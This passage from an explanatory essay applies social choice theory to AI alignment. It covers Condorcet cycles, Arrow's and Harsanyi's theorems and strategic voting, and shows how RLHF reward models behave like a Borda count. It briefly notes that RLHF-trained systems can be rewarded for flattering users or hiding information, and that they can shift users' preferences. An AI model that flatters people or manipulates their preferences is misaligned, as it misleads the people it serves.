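| The person's immediate reaction only | Clickbait still wins, and the system can't plan ahead |
| One version of the person that the designer considers right | The designer has to say which version that is |
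| Every version the person could become, all of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often the only permitted action is again to do nothing |

They compare ordinary RLHF for chatbots to the second row, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have swayed them. A year before the GPT-4o update, they observed that this kind of training could reward flattery or hiding information.

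Bob's numbers are invented, and a toy example can't show how often real systems change people in this way. More importantly, the same mathematics would describe a good teacher if the conspiracy theories were replaced with a subject that Bob finds dull until he knows something about it. So no formula based only on ratings before and after can separate manipulation from education. Someone has to judge whether the influence was legitimate, which raises the question of whether informed or idealised preferences should count for more than actual ones. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of this.

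A company should therefore record what people want before they have used the system much. It can then compare regular users with similar people who haven't used the system. If the users' preferences have changed and the others' haven't, the system probably contributed to the change. The company could also show users what they said six months earlier and ask which answer they stand by. A converted Bob would stand by the conspiracy theories, so his answer can't be treated as conclusive. But many people who have drifted into a habit would probably recognise it as one, which click data wouldn't reveal.

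## Can many people's preferences be combined into one consistent goal?

Even if each person had a consistent, fixed ranking of the options and reported it honestly, a developer who wants one goal for an AI system would still need an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective ranking or choice. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of these rules, goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who found in 1785 that majority preferences can be inconsistent even when every individual's preferences are consistent.

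### Three people and a chatbot

Ann, Ben and Cara have to decide what a chatbot should do when someone asks how to pick a lock.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Answer fully | Answer with a warning | Refuse |
| Ben | Answer with a warning | Refuse | Answer fully |
| Cara | Refuse | Answer fully | Answer with a warning |

Ann thinks adults should be free to learn what they like, and she can accept a warning. Ben thinks an answer without a warning is reckless. Cara would rather the chatbot didn't answer, but if it does, she doesn't want a warning.

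Ann and Cara prefer a full answer to a warning, Ann and Ben prefer a warning to a refusal, and Ben and Cara prefer a refusal to a full answer. Each behaviour therefore loses to another by two votes to one. Economists call this circle of majority preferences a Condorcet cycle. A company that changed its rulebook whenever a majority asked would never settle on one.

The company could hold two votes and then stop, but the result would depend on their order. If the first vote is between a full answer and a warning, and the winner then faces a refusal, the refusal wins. If the first vote is between a warning and a refusal, the full answer wins in the end. If it is between a refusal and a full answer, the warning wins. Whoever chooses the order can therefore get any of the three results without changing anyone's mind.

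### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps majority voting is just a bad rule. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble is more general. He listed conditions that a rule for combining rankings might be expected to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives them in what is now their usual form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a result whatever rankings people turn out to have.
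- Social ordering: the result is a ranking of all the options, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two. Whether the group prefers a full answer to a refusal can't depend on what anyone thinks of warnings.
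- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever everyone else prefers.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting on each pair meets all of them except social ordering.

D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, gives a proof that is short enough to work through with Ann, Ben and Cara, if none of them is ever indifferent between two options. Because of independence, the group has to settle each pair of options by looking only at how the three people rank that pair. D'Antoni shows that, given the Pareto and ordering conditions, the group must also use the same method for every pair and favour neither option in it. When all three people agree, Pareto settles the matter. When they don't, one person stands alone against the other two. The whole rule therefore comes down to whether Ann wins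 when she stands alone, whether Ben does and whether Cara does. Three yes-or-no answers make eight possible rules:

- Nobody wins alone (one rule). This is majority voting, and the rankings in the table produce a cycle.
- Everybody wins alone (one rule). The minority always gets its way, and the same rankings produce the same cycle in reverse.
- Exactly two people win alone (three rules). If they are Ben and Cara, the group goes against Ann whenever the three disagree. Suppose Ann's ranking is full answer, warning, refusal, Ben's is warning, full answer, refusal, and Cara's is full answer, refusal, warning. Ben alone prefers a warning to a full answer, so the group does too. Cara alone prefers a refusal to a warning, so the group does too. But all three prefer a full answer to a refusal, which completes a cycle.
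- Exactly one person wins alone (three rules). That person also wins whenever someone else agrees with them, so they always win and are a dictator.

Only the dictatorships always avoid cycles. For larger groups, D'Antoni looks for a smallest bloc of people whose preference between two options prevails when everyone else disagrees. If the bloc has several members, he splits it into two parts. He gives one part Ann's ranking from the table, the other part Ben's or Cara's, and everyone outside the bloc the remaining ranking, which recreates Condorcet's cycle. If the bloc has a single member who isn't a dictator, an example like the one that goes against Ann produces a cycle.

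Arrow's theorem shows only that any rule meeting the other four conditions will produce a cycle for *some* possible set of rankings. Many groups have rankings that don't produce one, so the political scientist William Riker claimed too much when he took the theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. A developer can also decide that one of the conditions isn't worth keeping.

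### Adding up utilities

Arrow's rule uses only rankings, which leave out how much people care. Adding up people's utilities instead creates another problem, because the winner can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale for each person. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem fixes each person's utilities only up to scale and zero point. Suppose option A has a utility of 1 for Ann and 0 for Ben, while option B has 0 for Ann and 0.6 for Ben. A wins by 1 to 0.6. Doubling all of Ben's numbers leaves his preferences unchanged, but B then wins by 1.2 to 1.

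In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility result still applies to every rule that combines people's utilities, not just addition, as long as each person's utilities are on a separate scale.

One repair is to score everyone's favourite option 1 and their least favourite 0. In the example this makes A and B tie, because B is Ben's favourite. Suppose someone then adds an option C that Ben likes more than B and Ann likes the same as B. If B lies 60% of the way from A to C for Ben, its utility for him falls back to 0.6, and A beats B again. The comparison between A and B depends on whether C is on the list, so the rule violates independence. The rule also treats someone who barely cares how a chatbot behaves as having as much at stake as someone whose safety depends on it.

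Adding up utilities requires comparing them between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes several kinds of comparison and the rules each allows. If we can compare the sizes of people's gains and losses, we can maximise the total, as utilitarians propose. If we can compare how well off people are, we can choose the option that leaves the worst-off person best off, a rule called maximin. If we can tell only whether each person is above or below some line, such as a poverty line, we can minimise the number below it. These rules can conflict. If one option gives two people welfare levels of 10 and 1, and another gives them 6 and 3, maximising the total selects the first option, by 11 to 9, while maximin selects the second.

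Arrow thought that comparisons of utility between people were meaningless. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng defends them on commonsense, conceptual and practical grounds. He draws on the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness, the smallest improvement a person can notice. If each increment counts equally for everyone, it can serve as a common unit. But a person who notices 100 increments between misery and joy would then count five times as much as one who notices 20, and it's hard to see why noticing smaller differences should give anyone more influence.

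People make rough comparisons of how much different people benefit all the time. Most would agree that a patient in severe pain gains more from a painkiller than one with a mild headache. Such comparisons are enough for many decisions, even though nobody can derive them from the patients' choices alone.

Even with a common scale, we still have to choose a rule for combining preferences. Norvig gave an example in a webinar described by the NYU Center for Data Science. A team wants to raise a speech-recognition system's accuracy from 97% to 98%, and the system's users have different accents. To raise the overall figure, Norvig said, he would ask "what's the biggest group?" and improve the system for them.

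For example, suppose 90% of users have a common accent and encounter errors 2% of the time, while the other 10% have a rarer accent and encounter errors 12% of the time. The average error rate is 3%. The team can lower it to 2% by cutting the larger group's error rate from 2% to about 0.9%, or the smaller group's from 12% to 2%. A one-point cut for the larger group lowers the average nine times as much as a one-point cut for the smaller group. A team trying to lower the average would therefore start with the smaller group only if its errors were more than nine times as easy to fix, which is possible, since a neglected group may have some easy problems left.

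Under maximin, the team would work on the rarer accent first. But maximin has the opposite fault, because it would put the slightest gain for one very badly served user ahead of a large gain for everyone else. No theorem proves which rule is right, and a team that reports a single accuracy figure is already using the average.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi found a different argument for adding up utilities. His paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) opens by granting that the naive idea of welfare as a sum of measurable, comparable utilities had not survived its critics. Harsanyi derived a sum from assumptions about lotteries instead:

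- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The group's preferences over lotteries satisfy the same axioms.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility W is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. If the group also prefers any option that makes someone better off and no one worse off, all the weights can be positive.

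The proof starts with the assumption about indifference, which implies that W depends only on the individual utilities. If a fair coin decides between two outcomes, each person's utility for the toss is halfway between their utilities for the outcomes. The group's preferences also satisfy the axioms, so W for the toss is halfway between its values for the two outcomes. With other probabilities, the halfway points become weighted averages. W must therefore be a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant, because no other function of them behaves this way.

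The theorem doesn't supply the weights. In the example with Ann and Ben, the group prefers A if Ann's weight is more than 0.6 times Ben's. Doubling Ben's utilities no longer changes the ranking if his weight is also halved, but someone still had to choose his original weight. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining an impartial observer who is equally likely to turn out to be any member of society. That observer has to compare Ann's life with Ben's, which takes interpersonal comparisons that the theorem doesn't require.

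Harsanyi's result doesn't contradict Arrow's because it concerns one fixed set of individual preferences. It doesn't specify how the weights should behave when people change their minds, which is what Arrow's independence condition restricts.

Sen objected to reading the theorem as a proof of utilitarianism, which holds that we should maximise total well-being. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function represents someone's choices among gambles, and it needn't measure how well their life goes. Suppose Ann and Ben are both cautious, and each one's utility function is the square root of their well-being. One policy gives them well-being of 100 and 0, and another gives them 36 each. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is 10 for the unequal policy and 12 for the equal one, so the group picks the equal policy, even though it gives a total well-being of 72 and the unequal policy gives 100. A utilitarian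 would object to that choice, but it meets all of Harsanyi's assumptions.

A defender of Harsanyi can reply that nobody has a separate measure of well-being to take the square root of. On this view, calling one gain twice as large as another just means that a person would accept certain risks to get it. This is a substantial philosophical claim about well-being that the theorem does not establish.

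In 1967 another economist, Peter Diamond, attacked the assumption that the group's preferences should satisfy the axioms. Suppose two patients have equal claims to one kidney. If the weighted sum is the same whichever patient gets the kidney, it is also the same if a doctor tosses a coin to decide. Yet many people think the toss is fairer than giving the kidney to one patient outright, and a group that prefers the toss for this reason violates the independence axiom for lotteries. The group could avoid this by counting "getting the kidney after a fair toss" as a different outcome from "getting the kidney", as Broome did with Maurice's holidays, but someone must then decide which differences in procedure should count.

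### Reasons to misreport

So far we have assumed that everyone reports their preferences honestly. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that people sometimes have a reason not to. If a rule accepts all possible rankings, always picks one winner, and can pick at least three different winners, then unless it is a dictatorship, there is some set of rankings for which a person can get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

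The Borda count, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, is easy to exploit by voting dishonestly. Borda is said to have replied to this objection that his scheme was for honest people. Each voter ranks the options, each option gets points for its place in each ranking, and the option with the most points wins. Suppose the lock-picking question has a fourth possible response, asking why the user wants to know, and places are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Ann now ranks the responses full answer, warning, question, refusal. Ben and Cara both rank them warning, full answer, question, refusal. The warning wins by 11 points to 10. But if Ann pretends to like the warning least, it gets only 9 points and the full answer wins with 10.

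How much misreporting matters for AI depends on who is voting. To gain by it, a person usually has to know roughly how others will vote. Someone paid to compare pairs of anonymous answers doesn't know this and has little reason to care. An organised campaign could have both that knowledge and a motive, especially if a company publishes its method and repeats the exercise every year.

Averaging scores especially encourages exaggeration. Suppose the three people rate how cautious a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 100, and their honest answers are 30, 50 and 70. The average is 50, but Cara, who wants 70, can raise it to 60 by answering 100. If the company uses the median, or middle, answer instead, the result stays at 50 however high her answer is. The median removes the incentive to exaggerate when people want the final score to be as close as possible to their own, but voters may still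 have reason to exaggerate when a company compares median scores to pick a winner from several options.

### Accepting the premises and rejecting the conclusion

Majorities can contradict themselves about principles as well as rankings, so a company might not avoid the problem by asking the public for principles and then applying them. In the 1980s the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described a court of three judges deciding a contract case. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if a contract forbade a certain action and the defendant did it.

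| | Did the contract forbid it? | Did the defendant do it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The philosopher Philip Pettit called the general problem the discursive dilemma. In 2002 he and Christian List proved that it extends beyond majority voting. When a group must judge two independent propositions and a third that combines them, no rule can do all of the following: accept every consistent set of individual judgements, always return a consistent and complete set of collective ones, treat all people alike, and decide every proposition by the same method, using only people's judgements about that proposition. Condorcet's cycle is the same problem,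 where the propositions are comparisons such as "a full answer is better than a warning".

The dilemma could easily affect a model rulebook. Suppose a company asks the public about these statements:

- A chatbot should refuse any request when answering is likelier to hurt people than to help them.
- Lock-picking instructions are likelier to hurt people than to help them.
- A chatbot should refuse to give lock-picking instructions.

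Suppose a third of the public believes that chatbots should refuse to give harmful instructions and that a particular set of instructions is harmful, so they want a chatbot to refuse to give them. Another third agrees that the instructions are harmful but thinks adults should decide for themselves. The last third accepts the principle but considers the instructions harmless. A company that follows the majority on both the principle and the facts will build a chatbot that refuses, although two-thirds of the public wants it to answer.

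Courts and companies can vote on the premises and deduce the conclusions. This gives them reasons they can apply to new cases, but it also produces some conclusions that most people reject. If they vote on the conclusions instead, the public gets what it wants on each question asked, but no principle covers other questions. A chatbot constantly gets new requests, so its rulebook probably needs premises. The company can still check the premises by asking people about a sample of the conclusions. If people reject many of these, either the principle or the company's view of the facts needs revision.

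Another possibility is to require a larger majority. In the chatbot example, a threshold above two-thirds guarantees consistency. Any three groups that each contain more than two-thirds of the public share at least one member, and that person would have to agree with both premises and reject the conclusion. But the threshold leaves many questions undecided, including the court's case, where none of the three answers would pass.

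### Options on a line

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting never produces a cycle if the number of voters is odd and their rankings are single-peaked. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, the one in the middle when voters are ordered by where their favourites fall on the line.

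The chatbot's behaviours can be ordered by caution, from a full answer through a warning to a refusal. Ann's and Ben's rankings fit this order, but Cara's doesn't, because she prefers both ends to the middle. If she ranked full answers last, the warning would beat each of the other behaviours by two votes to one. With her actual ranking, reordering the behaviours wouldn't help. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no order makes a Condorcet cycle of this kind single-peaked. Single-peakedness requires that nobody ranks the middle option last, and here each behaviour is somebody's last choice.

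Single-peaked rankings also remove the incentive to misreport, since nobody can pull the median towards their own favourite by exaggerating. But Black gives up unrestricted domain, because his result applies only to groups whose rankings happen to be single-peaked. Some political scientists think that discussion can help to make them so. Chatbots also vary in tone, length and political slant, not just caution. When people disagree on two or more dimensions at once, cycles can return even if everyone has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it. A company could put each dimension to a separate vote, but people who want more caution only if the tone is friendly would have no way to say so.

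If all rankings are equally likely, three people ranking three options produce a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or about 6%. The figure rises to about 9% for very large groups, and climbs much higher with more options. But real opinions aren't random, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that even small systematic departures from randomness can make cycles much rarer.

Cycles have been very rare in American ranked-choice elections since 2004, although a 2021 Minneapolis city council race produced one. So a company that consults thousands of people about a few options will probably not find a cycle. If it collects full rankings, it can check by comparing the options in pairs.

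Voting rules can give bad results even when there is no cycle. Suppose people rank three behaviours from best to worst: 34% choose full answer, warning, refusal; 33% choose warning, refusal, full answer; and 33% choose refusal, warning, full answer. If everyone votes only for their favourite, the full answer wins, although 66% of people like it least. The warning would beat either alternative in a head-to-head vote, but a company that asks people only for their favourite behaviour would not learn this.

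### Grades instead of rankings

People could also grade each option, for example as excellent, good, acceptable or bad, and the group could then rank the options by their median grades. The comparison between two options depends only on the grades those two receive, and the result is always a ranking. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki showed in 2007 that, with an odd number of people (at least three), median grading meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. Arrow said in a 2012 interview that his theorem didn't include this possibility and that it changes the nature of voting.

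Median grading depends on people using the grades in the same way. If Ann calls an answer "good" when it is merely harmless and Ben reserves the word for excellent answers, we learn no more from their grades than from their rankings, and an impossibility result close to Arrow's applies again. This is the same problem of interpersonal comparison, with words instead of numbers. One person's use of a scale can also vary, as the inconsistent scores for a chatbot's greeting showed. Clear descriptions of each grade and practice examples would probably help, but such training also tells people how to judge, so the designer's views can influence the results.

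The median also ignores how strongly people feel. If 51 people would gain slightly from a change and 49 would lose a great deal, majority voting and median grading can both favour the change. Weighting each vote by what the voter has at stake would maximise total utility. But this requires measuring the stakes on a common scale, and everyone has a reason to exaggerate theirs.

### Giving up one of Arrow's conditions

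Most voting systems give up independence. The condition sounds less compelling when applied to real options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Arrow's theorem cites the political scientist Gerry Mackie's example of the 2000 US presidential election. Under independence, whether the public preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush can't depend on where voters ranked Ralph Nader, even though Nader was on the ballot and relevant to the election.

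But a company that drops independence still has to choose a rule, and its choice can decide the outcome. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters:

| Number of voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
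| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count, with 2 points for first place and 1 for second, gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first-place votes, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The pairwise majorities form a cycle, and the ranked pairs method drops the narrowest one, A's one-vote win over B. That leaves B ahead of C and C ahead of A, so B wins. Each option wins under one rule, and all three rules have respectable defenders.

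Without independence, whoever writes the list of options gains influence over the result, because adding or removing a losing option can change the winner. This matters more for chatbots than for elections, because election candidates choose to run, while in RLHF the developer's own model usually generates the answers that people compare. The developer should at least check whether the winner changes when a few losing options are removed.

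Another option is to weaken the social ordering, for example by requiring strict preferences to be transitive but not ties. Gibbard proved in 1969 that this creates an oligarchy, a fixed set of people who always get their way when they agree and who can each block a strict group preference that goes against their own. If everyone belongs to the oligarchy, the group can't change anything unless everyone agrees. A chatbot still has to respond to the next request, so in practice deadlock keeps whatever behaviour the company chose at the start.

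Weak Pareto is hard to give up because ignoring it can mean overruling everybody. But there is a case for overruling them when they agree for incompatible reasons. Two men may both want to fight a duel because each expects to win. They can't both be right, so their agreement is weak evidence that the duel is a good idea.

### Drawing lots

Another way around the problem is to choose at random. The simplest method is to pick one person by lot and choose their favourite option. Nobody can gain by misreporting their favourite, because their answer counts only if they are picked, and then an honest answer gets them what they want. Each option's chance of winning equals the share of people who like it best, so a unanimous favourite always wins and minorities win some of the time.

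Language models already vary their answers at random, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest that developers could use this randomness when they combine people's preferences. On a controversial question, any single answer leaves out something important to one side, so a model that always gives the same answer may be unfair. They also discuss rules that pick several winners, which a chatbot could present as a list of views. This works well for opinions, but a chatbot can't both refuse a request and answer it.

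With random choice, two users who ask the same question may get different treatment for no reason that either would accept. The method also works very badly for dangerous requests. If 1% of people think a chatbot should explain how to make a nerve agent, and the chatbot follows the view of a randomly drawn person each time it is asked, it will give the explanation about 10,000 times per million such requests. A developer would have to exclude such behaviours before the draw, and would need another method to decide which ones to exclude.

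### More than one chatbot

People don't have to share a single system. If Ann wants full answers and Ben wants warnings, each could have a chatbot set up to suit them, and nobody would need to combine their preferences. This is the most attractive option when a choice affects only the person who makes it, as with tone or length, and many products already offer such settings.

It gives up on a common goal, and it fails when one person's settings affect somebody else. Conitzer and colleagues warn that badly designed systems could create a basis for conflict between groups, or between the AI systems that represent them. Even deciding which choices are private is difficult, since Sen showed that letting people make their own private choices can conflict with weak Pareto. In the lock-picking case, Cara may want refusals because she's worried about burglars. If so, having her own chatbot that refuses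 won't protect her, because the burglars will use Ann's.

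## How do language models already combine conflicting judgements?

A company that trains one chatbot on ratings from many people combines their preferences, even if nobody there chose a voting rule. Much of this happens in RLHF, when the developer turns the raters' comparisons into scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on which voting rule this amounts to.

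### From comparisons to a score

The reward model gives each response y a score r(y). The developer fits these scores to the raters' choices between pairs of responses, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

- probability that a rater picks y over z = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The model predicts an even split when two responses have equal scores, and predicts that 73% of raters will pick the higher-scoring response when it leads by one point. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. The model treats disagreement between raters as noise around one shared opinion, rather than as a lasting difference between them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as the utility function of a "mythical user".

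Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as, known as the reference model. The training maximises

- average score − (1/k) × KL divergence from the reference model

where the KL divergence measures how far the two models' probabilities differ, and k sets how hard the training pushes. The best solution makes each response's new probability proportional to its old probability times e^(k·r(y)).

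Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often, and 60% of raters prefer the first. The fitted scores differ by 0.41. With k = 1, the trained chatbot gives the first response 60% of the time, which happens to match the raters. With k = 5 it gives that response 88% of the time, and with k = 10, 98%. Halpern and colleagues call this narrowing preference collapse. The result also depends on the reference model. If it gave the second response nine times as often as the first, training with k = 1 would raise the first response's share from 10% to only 14%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) identifies this dependence as a bias built into standard RLHF.

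### The voting rule inside the reward model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what's wrong with their poem, and it can give a blunt critique (A), a tactful critique (B) or flattery (C). Of the raters, 60% rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% can't stand bluntness and rank them B, C, A. The blunt critique beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so it would win any sequence of majority votes.

The reward model puts the tactful critique first. To see why, take one prompt, assume unlimited comparisons with every pair equally common, and let each response have its own score. The fit minimises the sum, over all ordered pairs, of −P(y beats z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z)), where P(y beats z) is the share of raters who prefer y. At the minimum, a small change in r(y) makes no difference, which requires

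- the average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = the average over z of P(y beats z)

The right-hand side is y's Borda score, its average support against a randomly chosen rival. Up to a change of scale, this is the number of points y gets in a Borda count. The left-hand side rises with r(y), and it is the same function of r(y) for every response if we count a response's comparison with itself as a tie. So a response with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward.

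This short proof comes from Halpern and colleagues, who trace its central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan and colleagues stated the result for RLHF.

In the poem example, the average support is 0.6 for A, (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7 for B and (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2 for C. The best-fitting scores are about 0 for A, 0.30 for B and −1.24 for C. They give these predictions:

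| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model gets each response's average right but every pair wrong. It predicts that most people prefer B to A, when most prefer A. If the developer removes C, the only remaining comparison is between A and B, which A wins 60–40.

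Borda scores favour responses that few people object to. Here 40% of raters put the blunt critique last and none put the tactful one last, so there's a good case for the reward model's choice. Critics usually object that the same rule favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

A response's Borda score is its average win rate against the responses the developer compared it with, so the choice of those responses also affects the result. The same applies to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which shows users answers from two anonymous models, asks which is better, and ranks the models by a Bradley–Terry fit. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top model is therefore roughly the Borda winner. They also note that the site compares new and highly ranked models more often than others, which could affect the ranking.

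The fit is also as vulnerable to dishonest voting as the Borda count. If the 60% who like bluntness pretended to prefer flattery to tact, B's average support would fall to 0.4 and A would win. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a training method, Median-of-MLEs, in which raters gain little by misreporting their preferences.

### Labelling each pair by majority vote

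Some developers ask several people about each pair of responses and keep only the majority's answer, which changes the voting rule. If every pair carries its majority label, the fitted model ranks responses by how many rivals they beat, which is the Copeland rule. A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A, the blunt critique, wins.

A 51% majority then counts as much as a unanimous vote. That makes sense if the question has a correct answer and the minority got it wrong. If the raters want different things, storing only the majority's answer discards the evidence that they do. Neither rule is clearly better for the poem, but a company should know that it's choosing between them when it decides how to store its labels.

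### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often produce the same answer in slightly different words, and the number of copies can change which answer wins. Suppose the poem data contain three extra versions of the tactful critique (B), which raters like exactly as much as the original. B is now compared with A (0.4 support), three copies of itself (0.5 each) and C (1.0), for an average of 0.58. A still averages 0.6, so it retakes the lead even though nobody's opinion has changed. B's average fell because its easy win over C is now a smaller share of its comparisons.

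A copy of a response can also help that response win. Suppose that, instead of flattery, C is a copy of B, the tactful critique, with a spelling mistake. Everyone could reasonably prefer the correct version, so the rankings can stay the same. B now beats A only because the worse copy is included.

Procaccia and colleagues, whose result Halpern and colleagues report, proved that the standard fit has this weakness and proposed a correction. They place the responses in a space where similar texts are close together, and weight each response by the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other response. Four near-copies then share roughly the weight that one would have had, which restores B's lead in the first example.

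The correction assumes that raters treat similar texts similarly, so it doesn't cover cases where everybody notices a small spelling mistake. It also requires someone to decide which texts are similar. Software that compares wording may classify two answers as almost identical when they differ only by the word "not".

### When every rater agrees and the model doesn't

If each response has its own score, the reward model at least preserves unanimous preferences, because a response that everyone prefers to another gets a higher Borda score. Real reward models have to score responses that no rater has seen, so they calculate scores from features of the text, and one set of parameters has to fit every comparison.

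Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a fitted reward model can break unanimity by scoring one response above another that every rater prefers. They studied reward models that add up fixed features of a response, each multiplied by a learned weight. The result holds for a broad class of fitting methods, including Bradley–Terry. According to Halpern and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy later extended it to more complex reward models.

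As a simplified example, suppose a reward model scores answers only by length. Ten raters all prefer a 100-word answer to a 110-word one, because the extra ten words are padding, but nine of the ten prefer a detailed 300-word answer to either. The comparisons with the 300-word answer affect the fit most because they involve the largest differences in length. The model therefore learns to score longer answers higher, including the padded answer over the concise one.

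Real reward models use far more information than this, and we can't tell from the theorem how often they rank a pair differently from a unanimous group. If several people have rated the same pairs, a developer can check by taking the pairs on which they all agreed and counting how many the model ranks the other way.

### What comparisons leave out

We can't tell from the raters' rankings whether the blunt or the tactful critique would do more good. Suppose the 60% value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average utility is 0.6 for A and 0.94 for B, so the reward model picked the better critique. But the rankings would be the same if the 60% valued B at only 0.2 and the 40% valued A at 0.8, and then the averages would be 0.92 for A and 0.52 for B.

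Researchers measure this kind of loss by *distortion*, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users' average utility is half of what it could have been. The definition puts everyone's utilities on a common scale from 0 to 1, so it assumes an answer to the problem of comparing utilities between people.

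Gölz and colleagues ask how large distortion can get when each person follows their own Bradley–Terry formula. Someone who values y at u(y) and z at u(z) picks y over z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))). A larger β makes choices follow utilities more reliably. With β = 5, a person picks their favourite 99% of the time if the utility gap is 1, and 62% of the time if it is 0.1.

These errors are informative because people make more of them when they care less. If one person made the same comparisons thousands of times, a developer could work out how much they cared about each difference. But raters usually make each comparison once, and the developer then pools their choices, which can obscure which response is most valuable. Suppose 20% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. The special response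 has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others. But with β = 5, every comparison comes out almost exactly 50–50, so the pooled data give almost no indication of which response is special.

By refining this example, Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

- D(β) = β/(4σ(β) − 2)

This is about 2.5 when β = 5, is close to β/2 when β is large, and approaches 1 as β approaches 0. Perfectly reliable raters are therefore the worst case, because the choices of someone who never makes a mistake reveal nothing about how much they care.

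The small repeat test described earlier allows a rough estimate of β for real raters. People preferred the same chatbot answer both times in 68% of comparisons, which is what would happen if they picked their favourite about 80% of the time. If the typical gap between two answers is a quarter of the utility scale, β is about 5.5 and D(β) is about 2.8. The quarter is a guess, so this only suggests that the relevant values of β are nearer 5 than 50.

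### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats, rather than giving each response a score. If we draw one response from this mixture and one from any other mixture, a random rater will prefer the first at least half the time. Voting theorists call this mixture a maximal lottery. In practice, developers approximate it by training a model to beat versions of itself.

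In the poem example, the blunt critique (A) beats both alternatives, so the method always selects it, whether or not flattery is on the list. In the lock-picking cycle, where each of the three behaviours lost to another by two votes to one, the method selects each a third of the time. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't change the balance between different answers, but adding slightly different copies can.

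The proof that Nash learning meets the limit takes only a few lines. The curve σ lies between two straight lines over the relevant range, and this gives

- (share of people who pick x over y) − ½ ≤ β(U(x)/4 − ℓU(y)), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β

Here U is average utility. Let x be the Nash mixture and y the mixture with the highest average utility. The Nash mixture wins at least half the time against any rival, so the left-hand side is at least 0. Therefore U(y)/U(x) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D(β).

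Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning for language models and tested it on summarising text. The test was evidence that the method can train a real model, but measuring distortion would also require knowing how much each reader valued each summary.

### How badly can RLHF do?

Gölz and colleagues found that RLHF does worse than Nash learning. If nothing limits how far the chatbot can move from the reference model, RLHF picks the Borda winner, and its worst-case distortion lies between roughly β (for large β) and D(β)². With β = 5, the upper bound is about 6.4. If a penalty keeps the chatbot close to the reference model, the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

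The following example, adapted from their proof with β = 5, shows how the exponential loss arises. There are three answers and two groups of users:

| | Value of X | Value of Y | Value of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose Z appears in the comparison data about 150 times as often as X or Y, so raters nearly always compare X and Y with Z rather than with each other. Y wins 3.6% of its comparisons with Z, because a few people like Y very much, and X wins 3.2%. The reward model therefore scores Y above X, although 71% of people would prefer X to Y.

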